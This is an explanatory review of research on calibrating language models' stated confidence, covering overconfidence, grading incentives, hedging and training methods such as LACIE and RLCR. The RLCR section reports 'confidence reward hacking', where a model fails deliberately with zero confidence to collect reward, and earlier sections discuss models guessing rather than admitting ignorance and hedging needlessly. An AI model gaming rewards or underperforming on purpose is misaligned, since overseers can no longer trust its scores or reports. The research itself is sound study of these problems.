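To find out how much of the miscalibration comes from training and how much from the chat format, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared three versions of six open models. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 70 billion parameters. The first version was the base model. The second was the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the third was the tuned model in the chat format, which separates the user's messages from the assistant's. The researchers took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. These are the averages over the six models:

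| Version | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Tuned model, plain prompt | 72% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Tuned model, chat format | 73% | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Tuning made the models more accurate but their confidence less reliable. It accounts for about 0.13 of the 0.16 rise in expected calibration error (ECE), and the chat format accounts for the rest. Since tuning usually combines training on example replies with RLHF, the comparison can't show which of them made calibration worse. In the six newer models, the confidence numbers they wrote also became less well calibrated after tuning, although Tian and colleagues had found that such numbers were often better calibrated than confidence estimated by sampling in models trained with human feedback.

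The chat format had another effect when the researchers asked for a confidence rating. They showed each model a question with one of its four options as the answer, placed either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message. The model had not chosen most of these answers, so they were its "own" only in the sense that they appeared in its turn. The table shows how much higher its confidence was when they did:

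| How the researchers asked | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 8 points |
| Percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 22 points |

GPT-5.2, a much newer model than the nine from 2023, shows the same bias, though less strongly. The size of the effect varies a good deal. With percentages, it was under 2 points for Llama 3.1-70B and 35 points for Qwen3-30B.

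If the models had deferred to users, they would have been more confident in the users' answers. The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. This could explain why asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is a poor check, since the answer is already in the assistant's turn, where the model is most confident in it.

A developer can reduce the bias without retraining by showing the model its answer as if a user had written it, then asking the model to rate it. Even then, the six models' confidence in the four options added up to well over 100% on average, so some overconfidence remained.

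### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in which Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn to give an answer, even a wrong one, rather than admit that they don't know. Grading contributes to this. Many tests give a model 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

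If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing would still pay at 5%. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points. For an answer with a probability p of being right,

average score for guessing = p − k(1 − p)

Guessing then beats abstaining only if p is greater than k / (1 + k).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Guess only above | Average score for guessing at 60% |
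|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

With a cost of 3, guessing at 60% earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

The grading rule can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose both models know the answers to 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. On the other 40, the first model guesses at random and gets 10 right, while the second abstains. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the guesser wins by 70 points to 60. If each wrong answer also loses 3 points, the guesser scores 70 − 90 = −20 and the other model still has 60. A developer who picks the model with the highest score will therefore choose the guesser under the first rule and the model that abstains under the second.

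The penalty for wrong answers has to match the use. One that suits advice about medicines would make a quiz assistant far too cautious. The test instructions also have to state the penalty, because it determines when the model should abstain.

Even a well-chosen penalty doesn't reward good hedges. An answer marked "I think" gets the same score as one marked "I'm certain", so a developer can train out the hedges that raters dislike without lowering the model's test score. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, avoid this because they score the stated confidence itself. On ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated confidence got a worse Brier score than a constant figure would have, which a count of right answers would not have revealed.

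### When models hedge too much

A model that hedges everything also fails its users, and both OpenAI and Anthropic discourage this in their rules. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sets a difficult mathematics problem. A confident wrong solution breaks the rules, but so does replying that the question is too hard. OpenAI prefers that the model attempt a solution and point out the doubtful assumption. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid wishy-washy answers, needless caveats and overcautious replies to medical or legal questions. It also considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, and calls this "epistemic cowardice".

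Too much doubt can also harm decisions. In the first 20 rounds of the Marvin game, one group saw five correct answers worded with doubt. It chose correctly only 66% of the time in those rounds, compared with 76% for the group that saw confident errors. Following the wording exactly would again have given 75%. Overconfidence did more lasting harm in this small experiment. Once the wording became reliable, the group that had seen confident errors reached only 86%, while the other group recovered to 98%.

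Current models do hedge too much on some subjects. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the model. Under the heading "Excessive uncertainty about experiences", the card reports that the model often hedges explicitly when someone asks about its own experiences. This doesn't show that the model hedges too much on other subjects, such as drugs or dates.

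Users complain about caveats too. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary" caveats and dead ends, and said the changes reflected user feedback. But the update also aimed for more accurate answers and less "overly declarative phrasing". The release notes don't show whether the removed caveats had appeared mostly with right answers or with wrong ones.

The effect of removing hedges depends on which answers lose them. Suppose a model hedges 240 of its 800 right answers and 120 of its 200 wrong ones. An update that removed half of the hedges at random would spare users 120 caveats on right answers, but raise the number of unhedged wrong answers from 80 to 140. An update that removed 200 hedges from right answers and 10 from wrong ones would spare users more caveats and leave only 90 wrong answers unhedged. A developer can tell these updates apart by grading a sample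 of answers before and after the change, but not by asking users which version they prefer.

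## Training a model to state its uncertainty

Removing caveats from a model's answers makes it hedge less often, but does not make it better at choosing which answers to hedge. To teach it to choose, a developer needs a training signal that depends on how likely each answer is to be right, or at least on how consistently the model gives it. Researchers have taken this signal from labelled examples, from the reactions of a simulated listener, and from scoring rules applied to the model's stated confidence.

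### Learning from labelled examples

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) got a language model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers, to their knowledge for the first time. They used GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic problem. GPT-3's strengths in arithmetic differ so much from a person's that copying the way people hedge would not have helped it.

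Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 examples, each made of a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence. To set the confidence, they sorted the questions into small groups by operation and number of digits, then measured how often GPT-3 was right in each group. If it got 32% of a group right, they labelled every answer in that group "32%". This method is crude, and they point out that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplication.

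The training problems involved only addition and subtraction, and GPT-3's median accuracy on them was 21%. One test set had questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, where its median accuracy was 65%. The other had multiplication and division. Lower is better for both scores:

| Source of the confidence | Several answers: Brier score | Several answers: calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier score | Multiplication and division: calibration error |
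|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number written after training | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probability, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True" after training | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| The same figure every time | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

GPT-3's written percentages did best by a wide margin on questions with several answers, but on multiplication and division they were no better than giving the same figure every time. GPT-3 was underconfident on the questions with several answers because it had learned its percentages from harder problems. It also seemed to write only percentages that had appeared in training. Putting 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as training on 10,000.

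*Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) used phrases instead of numbers to express confidence. After GPT-3 learned to express doubt, it was right 74% of the time when it did so and 83% of the time when it didn't. After it learned to express certainty, it was right 79% of the time whether or not it expressed certainty, so readers couldn't use those phrases to judge which answers were more likely to be right.

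A developer can also train a model to say "I don't know". *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) offers a way to score the result by comparing the model's answers before and after training. Prudence is the share of questions the model can't answer correctly on which it now declines. Over-conservativeness is the share of questions it used to get right on which it now declines. The two combine into one score:

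honesty = (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness) / 2

Suppose a model got 60 of 100 questions right before training. After training, it declines 30 of the 40 it got wrong, still gets the other 10 wrong, and declines 9 of the 60 it got right. Its prudence is 0.75, its over-conservativeness is 0.15, and its honesty is 0.80. A model that declines every question and a model that never declines would both have an honesty score of 0.5.

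These labels all require knowing the right answers. Eikema and colleagues don't need them, because they aim for faithful uncertainty, where the stated confidence matches the model's internal confidence. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, measured internal confidence by how often the other samples contradicted each answer, and converted it into a phrase. "Possible" covers confidence from 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" from 0.55 to 0.70, and "certain" anything above 0.90. At 0.55, the unhedged reply about the two drugs would become "It is possible that ibuprofen and sertraline do not interact." In one version, a second model worked the phrase into the sentence, and in the other, a template added it at the end ("It is possible"). Making the data took 15 hours, and training took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

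The scores below are for faithfulness (cMFG) on PopQA:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks for hedges | Trained, phrase in the sentence | Trained, phrase at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The largest model did almost as well on two other sets of questions, scoring 0.76 and 0.77. Hedging every answer the same way can score about 0.75, so these results don't prove that the model fits its hedges to individual answers. The published examples suggest that it does, since its phrases range from "very likely" to "unlikely".

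The training can also make a guess sound like a denial. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. This faithfully expresses the model's internal confidence of 0.25 in its guess, but it sounds as if someone else had suggested Elsley and the model was disagreeing. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm probably wrong" would be clearer.

### Why labels go out of date

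A confidence label records how one model performed at one time. Suppose a developer measures 60% accuracy on questions about drug interactions and trains the model to state 60% confidence when answering them. An update then adds newer drug leaflets to the training data, and accuracy rises to 85%. If the model still states 60%, it is underconfident by 25 points, and a patient may ignore good advice. If guidance changes and old answers become wrong, the model can become overconfident instead.

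*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists several newer training methods, including one that trains a model to copy the confidence of a larger, better-calibrated model. These confidence labels can be wrong from the start, because the smaller model may not have learned the facts that made the larger one confident.

The harm from outdated confidence labels depends on what the model learned from them. A model that learned to answer "60%" to questions about drug interactions will keep giving that figure as its knowledge improves, but if it learned to use a signal in its own activations, its stated confidence can rise with that signal. Lin and colleagues found evidence that GPT-3 relied partly on such a signal, but its underconfidence on easier questions shows that it had also learned the general level of its training labels.

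Relabelling after every update would solve the problem but would require new samples each time. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model's answers vary, fit a curve that converts this spread into a probability of being right, and then reward the model for stating that probability. They report better calibration than the methods they compared it with, including on tasks the model had not seen in training. Because these targets are computed in advance, they can still become outdated as the model trains. Basing the reward on the answer the model has just given avoids this, since the reward then reflects what the model knows now.

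### Training against a listener

A reply can sound sure without any words that express certainty, for example because it gives a lot of detail or a made-up memory of seeing a film in the cinema. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) therefore trained models on how a listener reacts to the whole reply.

They had Mistral-7B answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. A second copy of the model played the listener and gave the probability that it would accept each answer. It was supposed to ignore its own knowledge but didn't do so reliably, so the researchers hid the answer itself and left only the surrounding words. They then ranked the possible outcomes:

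1. the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one (equally good)
2. the listener rejects a right answer
3. the listener accepts a wrong answer

They built about 14,000 comparisons, each between two replies to the same question, and trained models to make the better reply in each pair more likely. The flat denial about ibuprofen and sertraline would rank lowest if the listener believed it. The hedged denial would rank highest if the listener rejected it because of the hedge.

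These are some of the results on new trivia questions, with the same simulated listener:

| Model | AUROC | ECE | Accepted answers that were right | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.12 | 56% → 69% | 1% → 25% |
| Llama 3-70B, base | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.27 → 0.14 | 58% → 84% | 13% → 33% |
| Llama 3-8B, chat | 0.59 → 0.72 | 0.23 → 0.12 | 64% → 70% | 3% → 8% |
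| Llama 3-70B, chat | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.21 → 0.15 | 76% → 79% | 2% → 5% |

The base models learned to decline many questions, although no training example showed them doing so. They tended to decline questions that they had got wrong before this training. The listener helped the base models more than the chat version of Llama 3-8B. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained the chat model simply to prefer right answers to wrong ones, it reached an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.11, practically the same as with the listener. Across the base models, AUROC was an average of 13 points higher with the listener than with this simpler training.

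The training also changed Mistral-7B's answers to TruthfulQA's misconception questions. Judge models rated 55% of the answers truthful, up from 27%, and 90% informative, down from 99%.

Five online workers then played the listener for questions whose answers they didn't know. They accepted 32 of the untrained Mistral model's 42 wrong responses, but 17 of the trained model's 41. The number of right answers they accepted was almost the same, 31 for the untrained model and 30 for the trained one. The test was small, but it suggests the training didn't just exploit quirks of the simulated listener.

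The method teaches a model to be persuasive when it is right, which has drawbacks. When asked for the date of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the trained model gave the month, a confidence of 100% and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this tone annoying. A more serious risk is that, on unfamiliar subjects, the model could use the same authoritative tone for wrong answers it judges to be right.

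### Rewarding paragraphs that help a reader forecast

LACIE's listener only accepts or rejects an answer. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead have a reader assign probabilities to the possible answers after reading a whole paragraph. They call a model linguistically calibrated if the reader's probabilities are calibrated.

"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs in response to the same request, and a stronger model summarized them in one paragraph that stated a confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. If seven of ten paragraphs about taking ibuprofen with sertraline named bleeding as the main risk and two named serotonin syndrome, the summary would give these answers confidences of about 70% and 20%. Fine-tuning on these summaries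 taught Llama to state its own confidence in the same way.

The second stage used reinforcement learning. For each paragraph there was a related question with a known answer. A simulated reader listed the answers the paragraph suggested and gave each a probability. The reward was

reward = log(probability the reader gives to the right answer)

If the reader gives bleeding a 70% probability and bleeding is the right answer, the reward is −0.36. If the paragraph had led the reader to give it only 5%, the reward would be −3.0. The model therefore earns more reward by spreading its confidence over several possibilities when it is unsure and committing to one when it has good reason to.

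Band and colleagues compared this model with one trained on the same trivia questions to answer correctly without stating any confidence. Readers' forecasts were much better calibrated, and at least as accurate, when the model stated its confidence. This held for both people and simulated readers on trivia, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. The forecasts were about as well calibrated as those based on GPT-4's paragraphs, although GPT-4 got far more facts right. The researchers told readers to ignore their own knowledge, so the results apply best to people who rely entirely on the model.

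The model also wrote short biographies, a task absent from its training, and its claims in them were reasonably well calibrated. Its accuracy also rose, but Band and colleagues attribute at least part of this to vaguer claims. A claim such as "He has made significant contributions to the automotive industry" is easier to get right than a date but less useful. A developer should therefore check that a model trained in this way still gives specific details when it can get them right.

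### A reward that makes honesty pay

Lin and colleagues had called reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule the more principled approach, but supervised training was easier to set up through OpenAI's interface. Three years later, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied such a rule to reasoning models. Developers usually train these models with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes confidence irrelevant to the reward. The new method, RLCR, has the model write its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q from 0 to 1. It then subtracts the squared error of the confidence from the usual point:

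- right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- wrong answer: 0 − q²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only if q equals p, so the model does best by stating the real probability, which gives an expected reward of p². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, claiming certainty earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, and stating 30% earns 0.27.

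The reward also has to favor accurate answers, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. Under RLCR, this earns 0. An answer that has probability p of being correct, and is given with stated confidence p, earns p² on average, which is more than 0 whenever the answer has any chance of being correct.

Other combinations fail this test. Suppose the developer replaces the squared error with the log score, another proper scoring rule, which adds ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest coin flip, with p and q both 0.5, then earns 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. The surely wrong answer at 0% still earns 0, so the model does better by being wrong on purpose. The table gives the expected reward for stating the real probability under four schemes:

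| Chance of being right | Correctness − squared error | Squared error alone | Correctness − 2 × squared error | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.24 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first scheme always gives a higher expected reward for higher accuracy. With the log score, a model can expect more reward from failing deliberately than from attempting a question it has less than about a 65% chance of answering correctly. Doubling the weight on the squared error creates the same incentive below 50%. The log score causes this problem because it is unbounded, so the penalty for an honest but unlucky forecast can outweigh the single point for a correct answer. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper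 scoring rule avoids the problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

Band and colleagues could safely use a log score because theirs depends on the probability given to the right answer, not on how well the model judged its own answer. A paragraph that names only a false answer leaves almost no probability for the right one, so it gets a very low reward.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call the loophole confidence reward hacking. Damani and colleagues had found no clear evidence of it when they trained for accuracy and calibration together, but Tan, Lin and colleagues report that models exploit it selectively on practical datasets. They also propose safe rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. One such reward is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for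 a wrong one. At p = 0.6, overstating the confidence by 20 points lowers the expected reward by about 0.08, and understating it by as much lowers it by about 0.04. Under RLCR, either error lowers it by 0.04. Safe rewards would suit a medical assistant, for which false reassurance is the worse mistake.

RLCR's reward is also related to the quiz penalties in the previous section. Suppose a model takes many quizzes with different penalties for a wrong answer. It answers when its stated confidence is above a quiz's break-even point and abstains otherwise. Its average score, with the lenient quizzes weighted more heavily, equals RLCR's reward. RLCR therefore trains the model for many levels of risk at once, and the reader can apply her own.

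### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answers. They tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

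| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: AUROC | Other datasets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 54% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence model | 63% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 54% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

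After training for correctness alone, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR made the confidence informative and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. It also outperformed a second model of the same size trained only to predict whether the first was right. The average probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence on HotpotQA (0.72), but it was badly overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.36.

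The reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Prompting the model trained for correctness to write such an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, but cut the average reply from 249 tokens to 113. A developer who needs short replies can therefore leave out the analysis and keep most of the improvement.

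On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. RLCR still transferred better than the separate confidence model. Damani and colleagues suggest this was partly because the answers kept improving during training, so the confidence had to keep adapting, but they didn't test this explanation.

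### When a model never tries a low number

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model actually writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three reasoning models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their replies, even though many of the answers were wrong. The paper shows that training pushes each confidence value up or down by

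chance of writing the value × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model almost always states its confidence as 0.95 and writes 0.30 only once in 1,000 replies. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, writing 0.30 would raise the expected reward by about 0.42. But because the model so rarely writes 0.30, training pushes it towards that number with a strength of only 0.001 × 0.42, or about 0.0004. The model can lower its average overconfidence by moving between a few high numbers, without learning which answers should get low ones. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

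The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, uses labelled examples again, but only to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. Each reply's confidence label is the average of the share of the 50 replies that were right and that reply's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 were right, the right replies get (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8 and the wrong ones get (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3. The labels still average 0.6, but they also teach the model to tell its right replies from its wrong ones. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each confidence value. It learns confidence from all the replies but reasoning only from the right ones, so it doesn't copy its own mistakes.

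The paper tried this before five reinforcement learning methods. Besides RLCR, they include the method of *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which rewards confidence in an answer the model has already given. A model can't profit from a deliberately wrong answer if the answer is fixed, so this closes the loophole in another way. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B over eight mathematics datasets and eight others:

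| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | Other accuracy | Other AUROC | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.72 | 0.34 | 45% | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT alone | 59% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 46% | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 65% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 44% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 46% | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 66% | 0.81 | 0.17 | 44% | 0.70 | 0.24 |
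| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 68% | 0.87 | 0.14 | 46% | 0.74 | 0.19 |

Combining CalibSFT and RLCR worked better than using either alone. The table also weakens one of the paper's claims. The AUROC did not rise in the paper's plot of an RLCR training run, but in the table, RLCR without CalibSFT raised it from 0.72 to 0.82 on mathematics. The narrow range of starting numbers therefore limits what RLCR can learn, but it can still learn to separate right answers from wrong ones.

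Two newer proposals change what the reward applies to. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that training a model through a confidence number written as text is inefficient, and replaces the number with a readout that training can adjust directly.

### Flagging doubt before the answer

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a confidence figure given at the end with a marker that the model writes in the middle of its reasoning when it is unsure of a fact. The figure comes too late to change the answer, but software can respond to the marker by searching for the missing information.

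They rewarded the figure at the end with 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is RLCR's reward in another form, since 1 − (1 − q)² equals 2q − q². Their results on factual questions are also similar to RLCR's. Training raised accuracy slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, and cut the ECE from 0.38 to 0.05. The share of wrong answers in which the model stated more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 35.8% every time would have scored 0.230, so the model had learned more than its average accuracy.

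For the marker, they set these rewards:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is 7p − 2 points without the marker and 3.5p with it. Using the marker gives a higher expected score when p is below about 57%. A developer who wants more searches can change this threshold by adjusting the rewards.

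The model's average accuracy on six datasets rose from 18% to 29%, but this increase probably overstates how much it learned about facts. Before training, only 59% of its replies ended with the answer line the grading program looked for, compared with almost 100% afterwards. If all replies without that line were counted as wrong, accuracy among the replies that had it was about 30% before training and 29% after.

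The gain in flagged errors is more convincing, with the share of wrong answers accompanied by a marker rising from 38% to 59%. Guo and colleagues also trained a probe to select which markers should trigger a search. On their development questions, the whole system sent 88% of wrong answers for a search (576 of 653), compared with 15% before training (128 of 848). About 83% of its searches were for wrong answers. A drug assistant could use such a marker to look up sertraline before writing about ibuprofen.

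### Accuracy, new subjects and discrimination

Models can learn to state their uncertainty without greatly reducing their accuracy, though sometimes the loss is larger. Eikema and colleagues' models lost between 0.5 and 3.6 points. A model trained with RLCR lost less than a point on the kind of question it was trained on. Damani and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on 500 uncertainty analyses, mostly written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, before applying RLCR to mathematics. Its accuracy on other subjects dropped to 44%, compared with 51% without the fine-tuning. CalibSFT caused no such drop, perhaps because its examples came from the model's own replies and so disturbed its other abilities less. Models trained with LACIE were about as accurate as before on the questions they answered, but they answered fewer.

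Calibration is worse on new subjects for every method with a reported comparison. With RLCR, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 elsewhere. When CalibSFT preceded RLCR, ECE rose from 0.09 on mathematics to 0.18 elsewhere. A hospital that buys a model trained on trivia should therefore check its calibration on medical questions before relying on its stated confidence.

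Discrimination is harder to improve than calibration. On subjects outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE, from 0.47 to 0.25, but the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model became less overconfident but slightly worse at identifying its errors. A developer could have achieved much the same by lowering all the model's stated confidence levels. Reinforcement learning improved both scores, but the best AUROC on these subjects was 0.74. Judging by Yona and colleagues' simulation, a model at that level would still have to withhold many right answers to avoid errors.

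The format also affects discrimination. When CalibSFT and RLCR trained the model to write "low", "medium" or "high", the AUROC on mathematics was 0.80, compared with 0.86 for percentages. Three words can't rank answers as finely as a hundred numbers, so it makes sense to train the model to state percentages and then convert them into words for the reader.

The methods differ most on mistakes that a model repeats every time. Suppose all ten sampled answers wrongly state that ibuprofen and sertraline do not interact. Eikema and colleagues' method would label this claim "certain" and train the model to state it with full confidence. RLCR would give that fully confident answer −1, the worst possible reward, and push the confidence down. The lower confidence can carry over to new questions only if the model's internal states differ between such errors and well-founded answers. RLCR also requires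 a training set with recorded correct answers.

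## Measuring what readers believe after a hedged answer

A model trained with RLCR may write "60%" after answers that are right 60% of the time, and a reader may still be 90% sure that such an answer is right. More training can't rule this out, because the reader's confidence also depends on how the reader interprets the answer. To measure readers' confidence, researchers show people a model's answers and ask what they believe.

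The result depends on which question researchers ask. "How sure did the chatbot sound?" measures how readers interpret the confidence it expressed. "How likely is this answer to be right?" measures readers' own confidence in the answer. "How much do you trust this chatbot?" measures their trust in the whole system. A pharmacist who reads a chatbot's flat statement that ibuprofen and sertraline don't interact could say that the chatbot sounded certain, give the answer a 2% chance of being right, and still trust the chatbot to convert milligrams to grams.

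### What ordinary explanations convey

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person judged 40 answers, seeing only the question and the model's text. These texts came from real models, unlike the replies of the imaginary agent Marvin.

In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. The researchers estimated internal confidence from token probabilities, using P(True) for the trivia, and compared it with the readers' confidence. The calibration gap is the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between the two, and the discrimination gap is the difference in AUROC. Each cell gives the ECE (lower is better) before the AUROC (higher is better):

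| Model | Internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.29 / 0.60 | 0.23 / 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.59 | 0.11 / 0.69 |

Readers of ordinary explanations did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about an exam topic did not do noticeably better than the rest.

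Readers were mostly overconfident on the exam questions, but the choice of questions may explain part of that. The researchers picked questions that spread each model's internal confidence fairly evenly from low to high, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they came from. A reader who gave every answer an 85% chance of being right would have been perfectly calibrated on the larger set and 22 points too high on the smaller one. This can't explain the discrimination gap, because a reader who always says 85% has an AUROC of 0.5 on any set.

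### Longer explanations, more trust

For the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine versions of each reply. Each version combined one level of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115 words with a long explanation, 34 with a short one and 9 with none. The 179 new participants saw one version of each reply, chosen without regard to the model's internal confidence.

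Readers were more confident in answers marked "somewhat sure" than in those marked "not sure", and more confident still in those marked "sure", with a Bayes factor above 100 for each step. (A Bayes factor of 100 means that the data are 100 times as likely if there is a difference as if there is none.) Readers were also more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after a hedge and answer alone.

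Readers were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (average AUROC 0.54) than with bare hedges (0.57). The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data are about four times as likely if length has no effect on this ability as if it has one. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality. They also cite research showing that people prefer longer explanations. Training on human preferences could therefore make replies longer, and so more convincing, without making them more accurate.

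This is a problem for a developer who wants the chatbot to explain its doubts. The added length may offset some of the doubt that the explanation is meant to convey. A one-line reason is worth testing against a paragraph.

The instructions also changed the content of the explanations, along with the hedge and the length. For example, GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen velocity as what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. When told to explain briefly why it was not sure, it gave a muddled reason and ended by naming a different option as correct. A reader could have doubted that reply because it contradicted itself, regardless of the words "I am not sure". A third experiment, with 81 more people, reduced this problem by having the models rewrite their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, and the results were similar.

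### A simulation of matched wording

Nobody in these experiments used a chatbot whose hedges followed its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated one by selecting from the ratings they already had. For GPT-3.5, their rule was:

- internal confidence up to 0.65: "not sure"
- above 0.65 and up to 0.75: "somewhat sure"
- above 0.75: "sure"

The researchers kept a rating only if the participant happened to see the version that the rule would choose. For example, if GPT-3.5's internal confidence in an answer was 0.55, they counted only the ratings of that answer's "not sure" versions. Since each hedge appeared about equally often, roughly 800 of the 2,400 ratings for GPT-3.5 would have remained.

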